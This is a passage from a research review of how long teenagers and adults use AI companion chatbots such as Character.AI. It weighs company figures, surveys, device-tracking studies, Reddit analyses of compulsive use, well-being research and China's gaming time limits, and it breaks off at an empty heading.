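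None of them tested teenagers either, who are at the centre of the lawsuits against Character.AI. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future research because they may be more open to emotional pressure. A 14-year-old who believes he is in love might find a begging message from Jessie harder to ignore than an adult stranger would.

Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use companion chatbot apps heavily and randomly assign some of them to a version without pleas, streaks or unprompted messages. With the families' consent and the company's records, they could follow hours of use, sleep and mood for several months. This would test both whether the design prolongs use and whether the extra use does harm. It would also be easier to justify than a trial that assigned children to hours of conversation with a chatbot designed to keep them talking, because nobody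 would have to use the app more than before.

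## How many hours people spend, and the reports of eight hours a day

Character.AI says its users averaged 75 to 80 minutes a day in 2025. Reports of teenagers who chatted for five, seven or 14 hours describe individuals, often on a single day, and few are backed by phone or platform records. But monitoring software has recorded a young teenager who averaged nearly five hours per weekend day on AI apps.

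### Averages for Character.AI, games and video apps

Character.AI's best-known figure for daily use, two hours, dates from 2023. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive in 2025, gave a lower average of 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites a company figure of 75 minutes. Both lower figures date from before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

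For comparison, the table includes an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower for all social media apps in 2025, which 9to5Mac reported.

| Product | Average per day | Where the figure comes from | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2025 | 75 to 80 minutes | The company | "Users" |
| Character.AI, 2026 | About 120 minutes | Bankruptcy declaration | "Active users" |
| TikTok | 95 minutes | The Decoder | Not stated |
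| YouTube | 84 minutes | The Decoder | Not stated |
| Instagram | 70 minutes | The Decoder | Not stated |
| All social media apps, 2025 | Over 90 minutes | Sensor Tower | The average mobile user |
| Roblox, 2025 | 2.7 hours | Company accounts | Accounts that logged in that day |

The table can't be used as a ranking. TikTok alone has a higher average than all social media apps together, presumably because its 95-minute average excludes people who don't use it.

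The two averages for Character.AI could describe the same behaviour if the higher one excludes people who opened the app and left almost at once. Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use, has also put the average at over two hours. For 2025, 75 to 80 minutes is the better estimate, because the bankruptcy declaration may repeat an old number.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* first gives the 75-minute figure in a sentence about Gen Z and Gen Alpha, who make up over half of the app's users, but later applies it to users in general, so it isn't an average for teenagers.

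Sensor Tower also estimates total hours. Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, according to DatingNews, compared with 330 million on dating and similar apps. The companion-app total is about 6.4 million hours a day, enough for 4.8 million people to spend 80 minutes each. Worldwide, time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. New users could account for all of that growth, even if no one chatted for longer.

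When younger children spend long days on screens, they are more likely to be playing games and watching videos. Aura, which makes a parental monitoring app, reports that YouTube and Roblox took up 86% of the time that children aged 7 to 12 spent in their top five apps in summer 2026. The children spent more than four times as much time on Roblox as on TikTok. These figures are shares of time, so they don't show how many children played for eight hours.

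### What surveys of teenagers measured

Surveys give a much clearer picture of how many teenagers have tried an AI companion than of how long they spend with one. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, and found that 72% had used a companion. About 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat*. Most users in the survey said they spent more time with friends than with companions, but that comparison doesn't show how many hours they spent with companions.

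Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got a far lower figure when it surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. 8% had used an AI companion, while 78% had used an AI assistant, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026) defines companions as products marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT if a teenager treats it as a friend. The Australian survey also included younger children.

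One in 11 American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they had used Character.AI, according to *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Star. This share is much closer to the Australian figure than to 72%.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) summarises two surveys from autumn 2026. Common Sense Media found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion. The JED Foundation, a youth mental health organisation, found that 12% of middle and high school students used AI for friendship or companionship, while 57% used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

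Questions about how often people use these products come closest to measuring how long they spend on them. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* found that 20% of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion did so at least daily. That 20% would include a child who only asks ChatGPT one homework question every afternoon.

### What children's phones recorded

Software on children's devices gives better evidence of how long they spend on AI apps. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that Aura's app collected from the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third had used an AI app. Those users averaged 2.4 minutes a day, and half of them averaged 11 seconds or less.

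These low averages don't contradict Character.AI's 80-minute figure. They include days when a child didn't use AI. Nearly four in five of the users had used ChatGPT, while only 128 had used Character.AI's app. The software also mainly timed typing, so it missed much of the time children spent reading replies.

A minority of children accounted for most of the use. The heaviest of the 2,072 users averaged 172.5 minutes a day, about 3.5% of all the AI time recorded. Three quarters of users averaged 50 seconds a day or less, so the other quarter must have accounted for at least 87% of the time.

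The highest average on weekend days was 4 hours 46 minutes, for a child aged 13 or 14. An average is stronger evidence than a report of a single day, but the study accepted children with as little as two weeks of data, so this one may cover only a few weekends. Maheux and colleagues don't say which app the child used, and it may have been ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Aura's users, counted messages instead of minutes. It examined what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. Half of them used these apps on four days or fewer, and they typically sent an app six messages on a day when they used it. But one child sent 2,865 messages to a single app in a day. If each message and its reply took ten seconds, which is a guess, the child chatted for about eight hours. At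 five seconds, it would still be about four hours.

Users typed the most words on days when their conversations involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Children may therefore spend longer on the kinds of conversation that companion apps offer than on homework questions, so an average across all AI apps may be a poor guide to how long they use companion apps.

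### Where the reports of very long days come from

Six accounts of long hours on chatbots have specific figures.

| Reported time | Who reported it | Record of the time | Typical or exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 7 hours, girl of 14 | Her sibling, on Reddit | Probably her phone's screen-time total | A single day |
| Up to 5 hours, Quentin, aged 13 to 15 | Quentin, to a reporter | None given | His longest weekend sessions |
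| 14 hours straight, his friend Langdon | Langdon, to Quentin and a reporter | None given | One occasion |
| 2 to 4 hours a day, Ava, in seventh grade | Ava, a Reddit user | None given | Her usual day |
| Up to 6 hours a day, children of 10 and 11 | Schools, through Australia's regulator | None given | The upper end |
| "15+ hours", Reddit users | Researchers summarising posts | None given | Unclear, with no period stated |

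**The seven-hour day** comes from *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collected Reddit discussions between September and December 2024. One user wrote that their 14-year-old sister had spent over seven hours on Character.AI in a single day, and that their mother was alarmed when she discovered the girl's screen time. If the mother read the total on the girl's phone, this is the best documented of the six cases, but the researchers had only the sibling's post. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, which cites their work, describes this one case as reports of "14-year-olds" using the app for over seven hours.

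Quentin, a Pennsylvania teenager, told the New York Times that he talked to chatbots for about an hour after school and for up to five hours at a stretch on weekends. Even with five hours on both Saturday and Sunday, that comes to about 15 hours a week, or just over two hours a day. According to the article, his total over two years was "hundreds of hours". If that means 900 hours, he averaged about 74 minutes a day, almost the same as Character.AI's average user.

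Langdon's 14 hours were far outside that range. He told the reporter that he couldn't stop, and he gave up chatbots for months only because his tablet broke.

Ava's figure of two to four hours a day comes from WORLD's *My chatbot companion*. It is smaller than the others, but because she does this daily, three hours a day would be 21 hours a week, more than Quentin's heaviest possible week.

**The six-hour figure** comes from Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety. She said in September 2025 that schools had found children of 10 and 11 spending up to six hours a day with chatbots, most of them sexualised, according to Cyber Daily's *‘Clear and present’ danger* (2025). This is a secondhand report, and it doesn't include the number of children. Only 8% of the children in her agency's survey a few months later had ever used a companion, so six-hour days with one were probably rare.

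*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) covers 318 posts about Character.AI. It reports that many described use "often exceeding 15+ hours on the platform", but doesn't say whether that means per day or per week. Fifteen hours a day would leave nine for sleep, school and everything else, while 15 hours a week would match Quentin's heaviest weeks.

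Forum posts are also a poor guide to typical use. The researchers chose posts about overreliance, so they were bound to find heavy users. The writers may not all have been teenagers, either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a later study that also drew on Reddit, used software to identify posts that probably came from teenagers, based on clues such as references to parents and exams. Nobody verified the writers' ages.

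Some figures from lawsuits can be mistaken for measurements of use. Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* reproduces a message in which a Character.AI chatbot complained about "a daily 6 hour window between 8 PM and 1 AM". That window, which is actually five hours long, was when a boy in Texas could use his phone, not the time he spent with the chatbot.

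In another case, the lawyers for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide, wrote that he texted a character "at all hours of the day", according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mom Sues AI Chatbot Character.AI in Federal Lawsuit After Sons Death*. That phrase doesn't tell us how long he spent chatting. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that within months of starting to use an AI chatbot app, her son had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and withdrew from his family. Her testimony is evidence of how ill he became, but we can't infer his hours of use from his symptoms because someone can deteriorate like that on one hour a day or on eight.

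These accounts make it believable that some teenagers have used a companion app for eight hours in a day, but none documents a teenager who did so every day.

### The figure of 8 hours 39 minutes

Some claims of eight-hour use may come from a misunderstanding. Michigan Public's article about the Common Sense Media survey mentions that teenagers average 8 hours 39 minutes of screen time a day. This is Common Sense Media's figure for all of teenagers' entertainment on screens, including television, online videos, games and social media. Because the article is about AI companions, a hurried reader could take it as time spent with them.

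Common Sense Media collected that figure in 2021, the year before Character.AI opened to the public, so AI companions can account for very little of it. For a teenager, 80 minutes a day on Character.AI would be only about 15% of that total.

### How an average of one hour can include eight-hour days

The average can be about an hour a day even if a small group of people spend eight. Suppose 1,000 people use an imaginary companion app on a given day.

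| Users | Time each | Total hours | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 15 minutes | 140 | 14% |
| 200 | 1 hour | 200 | 20% |
| 170 | 2 hours | 340 | 34% |
| 60 | 4 hours | 240 | 24% |
| 10 | 8 hours | 80 | 8% |
| **1,000** | **1 hour on average** | **1,000** | **100%** |

The ten heaviest users are 1% of the total and account for 8% of the hours. Together with the 60 people who spend four hours, they account for nearly a third. Most users spend only 15 minutes, a quarter of the average. These numbers are invented, but the top 1%'s share is about the same as at OpenCharacter, where the founder's figures implied 6% to 8%.

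Without the ten heaviest users, the average would fall only from 60 minutes to 56. A company could therefore publish an accurate average every month without revealing whether it had such users. On an app with 5 million daily users and the same pattern, 50,000 people would spend eight hours there on a given day. Journalists could easily find dozens of them to interview, though they would be only 1% of users.

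The average does limit how many people can spend eight hours a day on an app. If the average is one hour, at most 125 of 1,000 users can have spent eight hours, and only if the other 875 spent none. Eight hours therefore can't be normal on an app with an average of 60 or 80 minutes.

A table for one day also can't show whether the same people come back for eight hours the next day. If ten people a day spend eight hours for 100 days, the same ten might account for all 1,000 eight-hour days, or 1,000 people might each have had one, perhaps while ill or during the holidays. The first case would be much more worrying, but the daily averages would be identical.

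### Errors in reported and recorded time

People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones. Maheux and colleagues note that many studies have found that most users can't accurately report their digital behaviour. Someone who checks an app 30 times a day has no single session to remember. When a reporter asks about chatbots, users may think first of their heaviest day and overestimate, or they may understate their use out of embarrassment.

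Researchers can check these estimates against phone records, but the comparison also has problems. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* describes one attempt with American teenagers. The researchers asked about a typical day over the previous 12 months, but tracking software recorded only three weeks of actual use, so they also asked about those three weeks. Of the 1,483 teenagers who agreed to install the software, only 495 had usable records. All 495 used Android phones, because Apple blocked this kind of tracking.

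In another study, *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring*, software recorded teenagers spending about four hours a day on their phones and one hour on social media. The surveys it cites report about five hours on phones and an hour and a half on social media. The surveys covered different teenagers, so faulty memory may not explain the gap. If it did, and people overestimated companion use by the same proportion as social media use, a reported eight hours would be a little over five.

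Records can also mislead, because companies and researchers have to decide what counts as use. A teenager might send a character one message every ten minutes from four in the afternoon until midnight, while doing homework and watching videos. She could truthfully say she talked to it for eight hours, but if each exchange took a minute, a log of active time would show about 50 minutes. Quentin told the reporter that doing two things at once was his "normal life", so some of his five-hour stretches may also have been intermittent use.

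A platform could resolve most of this uncertainty with data it already has. Its servers record when each message arrives, so it could count the time between messages as use unless the gap was longer than, say, five minutes. It could publish the share of accounts that passed two, four and eight hours of use in a day, and how many days a month they did so. Publishing results for several cutoffs would show how much the figures depend on the choice of cutoff.

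Users' ages would be harder to get right. Quentin and his friends could still use Character.AI after it barred under-18s, because they logged on too rarely for its software to detect that they were minors. The company's head of safety engineering said the software works best on active accounts, so it should be better at detecting the heaviest teenage users. A platform's logs would also leave out time spent on other apps, and Quentin used at least three.

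Garcia's lawyers have had access to all her son's chat logs, according to Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, but she testified that Character.AI had restricted her own access by calling the chats "confidential trade secrets". The company has since settled the lawsuit, so the public may never learn how many hours a day he spent on the app.

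## Studies of compulsive use and well-being

Doctors diagnose gaming disorder by loss of control and damage to a person's life, not by hours of play. There is no equivalent diagnosis for companion apps, so researchers borrow criteria from gaming and other addictions. Their studies show that some users have serious problems, but not how common such cases are. Among adult players in general, time spent on games has almost no link with well-being. People who use chatbots mainly for company report lower well-being, though many may have been unhappy before they started.

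### When heavy use counts as a disorder

According to the World Health Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with gaming disorder has lost some control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues or plays even more despite bad consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair an important part of life, such as family, school or work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. Studies suggest that the disorder affects only a small proportion of players.

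A student who plays for five hours a night might qualify for a diagnosis of gaming disorder if she has failed a year of her course and still can't stop, but not if she passes her exams and sees her friends.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists "internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needs further study. A person must meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months, according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. The criteria include preoccupation with games, deceiving others about how much one plays, and playing to escape. Hours played are not a criterion, but the manual's description of the disorder mentions "8−10 hours or more per day" and at least 30 hours a week, as quoted in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025).

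Research on chatbots relies more on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's general model of behavioural addiction, which has six components. A weakness of the model is that a serious violinist could show all six without anyone thinking she needed treatment. She thinks about music all day (salience), plays to lift her mood (mood modification) and needs longer sessions to feel satisfied (tolerance). She is restless when an injury stops her from playing (withdrawal), misses dinners with friends because of rehearsals (conflict), and starts playing again after vowing to quit (relapse).

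WHO's definition is less open to this objection because it requires serious impairment. The objection still applies in part, since anyone passionate about a hobby gives it priority over other things, and a teenager and his parents may disagree about whether a drop from an A to a B counts as impairment. WHO justified including the disorder partly by noting that clinics in many countries were already treating people with these problems.

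### The dispute over the word "addiction"

The debate about chatbots is at an earlier stage. Critics of the idea of "AI chatbot addiction" say there is too little evidence that people suffer real consequences or can't function. They also say that many questionnaires on technology use borrow questions from drug abuse research, so a keen user can score highly without being distressed or impaired. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* agrees that treating everyday habits as illness is a mistake, but argues that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also a mistake. Researchers at Drexel University use the word "overreliance" instead of "addiction", although the teenagers they studied often called themselves addicts.

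Calling heavy chatbot use an addiction affects how people respond to it. If it is an addiction, treatment should focus on the use itself. If it is mainly a way of coping with loneliness or depression, taking the app away may remove a comfort without making the person any less lonely.

### What 318 Reddit posts describe

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, the Drexel researchers applied the six components to posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum. They searched for posts between January 2023 and April 2025 that contained terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "craving", and had 5,535 after removing duplicates and deleted posts. They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds and checked its choices by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts. The paper describes the writers as having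 disclosed their ages, but the model could also select posts that only implied an age.

One researcher labelled all the posts and revised the labels in discussions with the team. A post could have several labels, so adding up the counts would count some posts more than once. The table shows the most common label for each component.

| Component | Most common sign | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration with their own use | 60 (19%) |
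| Salience | Attachment to a character | 43 (14%) |
| Withdrawal | Distress or annoyance at changes to the app | 22 (7%) |
| Relapse | Returning after quitting | 15 (5%) |
| Tolerance | Use that began casually and became serious | 13 (4%) |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 (4%) |

The evidence is strongest for conflict and weakest for the components that most resemble drug addiction. Only five posts described needing more time on the app, and only five described thinking about it after quitting. The most common sign of "withdrawal" was being upset about an update or a deleted character, which could happen to anyone who had spent months on a story. But nobody asked these teenagers about each symptom, so some may have had symptoms they didn't mention.

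The harms teenagers described were sometimes severe. In 40 posts, they described putting Character.AI ahead of schoolwork, friends or looking after themselves. Another 24 posts described damaged friendships or growing isolation, and 16 described giving up hobbies. Individual teenagers reported skipping classes or meals, losing sleep or getting worse grades. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, though that total may have included other apps. Another lay awake crying the night before an update, afraid of losing a character they loved.

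Some users did not think Character.AI had harmed them. One teenager asked whether spending a lot of time on it was really bad if it brought joy. Another had dropped out of school at 15 and seen many therapists, and had no reason to keep going until discovering the app.

Many people who wanted to stop had first realised how much the app was harming them (40 posts), and 36 posts asked for advice on quitting. In 18 posts, the writer had used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. Another 17 posts came from people who had lost interest because the company's filters made the characters dull, including one who had once spent over ten hours a day on the app. The filters restricted what characters could say, not how long people could talk to them, but they seem to have ended some very heavy use.

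### Role-play, companionship and endless questions

*The AI Genie Phenomenon*, from January 2026, examined 334 Reddit posts and comments, drawn from 14 forums, in which people of any age described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers sorted them by what kept each person coming back. The "genie" in the title refers to a chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want with hardly any effort.

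The largest group, with 125 entries, was **escapist role-play**. These users were absorbed in fictional worlds and often preferred them to their own lives. In 22 entries, users described a history of maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. The chatbot made the daydreams more vivid, and one user had built a version of a celebrity crush that could speak in his voice.

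Another 86 entries described **pseudosocial companionship**, in which the user was attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was common in this group. The third type, the **epistemic rabbit hole**, accounted for 13 entries from people who couldn't stop asking questions. One of these users said AI search had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube ever had. The remaining 110 entries didn't give enough information to assign a type.

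The distinction is useful because studies of chatbot addiction have mostly looked at companionship, but role-play was more common in this sample. Someone writing a hundred-chapter romance about a television character may not be looking for a friend. The types overlap, however, and the researchers had to choose one for each entry.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Preoccupation with the chatbot appeared in 55% of these, conflict with other parts of life in 32%, relapse in 23% and withdrawal in 19%. The study's list of reported symptoms doesn't include tolerance, the need for more and more use to get the same effect. Together with the five posts in the Drexel study, this gives little support to the idea that people develop tolerance to chatbots.

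The most common way people tried to stop was to quit outright, usually by deleting the app or their account. Thirteen people said this had helped and 15 said it hadn't. When users went to delete their Character.AI accounts, a message warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Replacing the chatbot seemed to work better. Of the 19 role-players who had turned to writing, drawing, gaming or other hobbies, 18 found them helpful. Spending more time with real people helped all four of the companionship users who had tried it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense, because role-players would miss the stories and companionship users would miss the relationship.

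### Why the posts can't show how common the problem is

The Drexel researchers chose posts because they described a problem, so the posts are a poor guide to how common the problem is or to typical hours of use. The researchers would have found much the same 318 posts whether the problem affected 1% of Character.AI's teenage users or 20%. Dividing the number of posts by the forum's 2.5 million members wouldn't show how common the problem is either, because most people with a problem never post about it and many members aren't teenagers.

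The percentages in these studies describe the posts, not chatbot users in general. For example, "19% were frustrated with their use" means 19% of posts that already contained a word such as "addict" or "obsessed". The posts are still good evidence that serious cases exist and of what they are like. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would have to ask a random sample of users the same questions.

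### Playing time and well-being

Some game publishers have given researchers records of how long people play. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined such records with surveys of 38,935 adults who played one of seven games, including *Animal Crossing* and *Gran Turismo Sport*. The players answered questions about their mood and life satisfaction up to three times, two weeks apart.

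The researchers compared each player's playing time and well-being with that player's own usual levels. For example, if someone who normally plays for an hour a day played for two hours a day over a fortnight, they looked at whether she felt worse than usual in the next fortnight. This method removes the influence of anything that stays the same about a person, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of things that change, such as losing a job.

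An extra hour of play a day improved mood by an estimated 0.03 points on a 13-point scale (95% range −0.09 to 0.16) and lowered life satisfaction by an estimated 0.04 points on an 11-point scale (95% range −0.15 to 0.09). Both ranges include zero. Vuorre and colleagues calculated that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood. Changes in mood and life satisfaction also had almost no effect on later playing time.

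People's reasons for playing were more closely related to how they felt. A one-point rise in playing for enjoyment, on a seven-point scale, was followed by a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction. A rise in playing out of a sense of pressure was followed by a fall in life satisfaction, but that result was less certain. Daily rewards and expiring season passes can create this kind of pressure, though the study didn't test those features.

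The result may not apply to the heaviest players. Fewer than 3% of the players' records showed more than three hours a day, so the ten-hour figure is only right if the tenth extra hour has the same effect as the first. The researchers left out sessions longer than ten hours, which they thought might be errors. For each game, at most 3% of the people invited took part, and those who dropped out were younger and less satisfied with their lives. If the dropouts' moods had changed in ways the surveys missed, the true effect could be positive or negative. All the players were 18 or older.

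Other studies based on playing records have also found little. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) found that people who spent more time playing either of two games were slightly happier. *Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime* (Ballou, Sewall and colleagues, 2023) followed 414 adult Xbox players for 12 weeks and found no effect large enough to matter in either direction. These players were much more committed, averaging over two hours a day, and many averaged more than five, according to PsyPost's *Extensive gaming shows no harm to adult psychological well-being*. Even the heaviest players showed no sign of lower well-being.

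In 2025, Ballou and colleagues studied 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo games and again found no significant link between playing time and mood, depression, life satisfaction or general well-being. But the participants played Nintendo's games for only 1.4 hours a week on average, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect. Players' well-being was much more closely related to whether they thought gaming helped or interfered with the rest of their lives than to how long they played, though people who feel low may judge their gaming more harshly.

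Gaming can still improve someone's mood during play. For *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues asked 8,695 players of *PowerWash Simulator*, a cleaning game, how they felt as they played. On average, their mood rose by about 3 points out of 100 from the start of a session.

### People who use chatbots for company

No published study has combined a companion app's own usage records with surveys on this scale. The closest is *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its survey covered 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat histories.

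About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. Their well-being was 0.48 lower than other users', with a 95% range of 0.25 to 0.70. For comparison, single people scored 0.47 lower than people in relationships. These figures are adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensely people had used the app, but not for earlier mental health, which the survey didn't track.

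The researchers also tried two broader measures of companionship. About half the participants described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and their well-being was also 0.32 lower. People whose donated chats contained more companionship also tended to have lower well-being. The result therefore doesn't depend on how people answered one question about their motives.

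The result depends partly on how the researchers measured well-being. They averaged the answers to six questions, three of which were about loneliness, social support and belonging. People who start using an app because they lack company will score badly on those three whatever effect the app has on them.

According to the paper's summary, the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intense users, a finding that is easy to misread. The intensity score combines daily time, the number of chatbots a person uses, emotional attachment and similar measures. Well-being was almost the same for lighter and intense companionship users. Among people with other reasons for using Character.AI, more intense users had higher well-being. Only for this reason was the gap between the two groups larger among intense users, at 0.7 compared with about 0.1 among lighter users.

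People who used the chatbot for companionship had lower well-being if they told it more about themselves, while other users who did so scored slightly higher. The most revealing messages were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them mentioned suicidal thoughts. Confiding in a chatbot may lower people's well-being, or people with serious problems may have more to confide. Like the result for intensity, this one was clear only when the researchers grouped users by their stated main reason for using the app.

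People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this use did more good, or less harm, for them than for people with larger social circles, as would be expected if the chatbots made up for missing friends.

### Whether use causes distress or distress causes use

A survey taken at one time can't show whether companionship use or low well-being came first, as the researchers acknowledge. Companionship users could report lower well-being even if the app had no effect on them. Suppose, for example, that an app has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely and average 3 on a well-being scale, while the other 800 average 5. If 60 people from each group use the app for companionship, those 120 will average 4.0 and everyone else about 4.7.

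Stanford announced the study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The word "may" is important because the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone to see whether they became lonelier.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially in any given period, which could mean asking for life advice as well as seeking company.

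Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. We would expect this pattern if loneliness and chatbot use reinforced each other, but the study measured isolation with a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict lower connection later. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

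A third possibility is that something else, such as a breakup, causes both. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and new babies, and found that none was followed by more chatbot use. They could still have missed causes they didn't ask about, such as an illness or a falling-out with a friend.

Other research suggests that the link between chatbot use and loneliness varies from person to person. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors. That fits the distinction between heavy use and compulsive use, although lonely people may be quicker to call their own use a problem.

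Companions may help in the short term. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that chatbots can improve people's mood for a while and make them less lonely. Kirk and colleagues also found a brief lift in mood after conversations with a warm chatbot, although the effect shrank over the month.

AI companions can comfort users in the short term and still harm them later. Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI study, compares AI companionship to a "social snack" in an article from Stanford University (2026). Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a similar contrast in research on Reddit users. After these users began talking about companion apps, their posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by similar users, but the users interviewed also described comfort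 and support.

Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening and always feels better afterwards, so he turns down two invitations a month that he would once have accepted. Researchers who asked about his mood after each chat would record about 30 small improvements a month, but if they counted his friends a year later, they might find that he had lost some. Another man might have turned down the invitations anyway, and he would only benefit from the chats. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what each man would have done without the app, and only an experiment lasting many months is likely to show that.

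## What time limits, design rules and lawsuits have changed

China's limits on children's gaming probably reduced the time they spent playing, but researchers haven't found that the children then studied more or felt better. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is harder to judge because it isn't clear how many teenagers stopped chatting and how many switched to other services. The first American laws on companion apps rely mainly on reminders, which may do little to shorten use.

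### China's limits on gaming

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. Since September 2021 they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The legal maximum for a week without a holiday fell from at least ten and a half hours to three.

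Game companies have to enforce these limits. Players register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. Children get round this by registering with a parent's identity card, tricking relatives into doing a face scan, or borrowing or buying an adult's account, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

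Some companies try hard to stop minors from getting around time limits. TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025) reports that Tencent, one of China's largest game companies, allowed minors 15 hours of play over 32 days, or about 28 minutes a day. If Tencent suspects that someone has rented an adult's account, the user has three minutes to verify their identity. Tencent had used this check more than eight million times since the summer of 2024, which suggests that it enforces the limits seriously and that account rental is common.

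### Why the largest study can't settle the question

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 rule with data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. It came from about 2.4 billion player profiles, which is more than China's population, so many players must have had more than one.

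The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. At reviewers' request, they also checked the weeks around the stricter 2021 rule.

| | Heavy play, before | Heavy play, after | Average weekly play, before | Average weekly play, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule | 0.77% of profiles | 0.88% | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 rule | 0.44% of profiles | 0.59% | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

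Play rose slightly after both rules. The 2019 rule probably didn't cause the first rise, because heavy play grew more over the same weeks in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. Zendle and colleagues also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in all 22 weeks and found no fall in heavy play among them.

However, Unity's data didn't include players' ages, and most players were probably adults. Tencent has said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the 2019 rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall rate of heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, which is much less than the normal weekly variation.

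The researchers had also decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds of heavy play as important. The equivalent decrease would be a halving, which a rule for minors could hardly have achieved if adults did most of the heavy play.

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that children may have played less while adults played more, but think it more likely that the policy didn't work. Children may have used adults' accounts, or moved to games from small companies that ignored the rule. Unity's data come mostly from small developers, so the study could have missed a fall in play in games from large companies such as Tencent. The study is good evidence that heavy play didn't fall overall in the games it covered, but only weak evidence about children's play.

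### What happened to children's playing time

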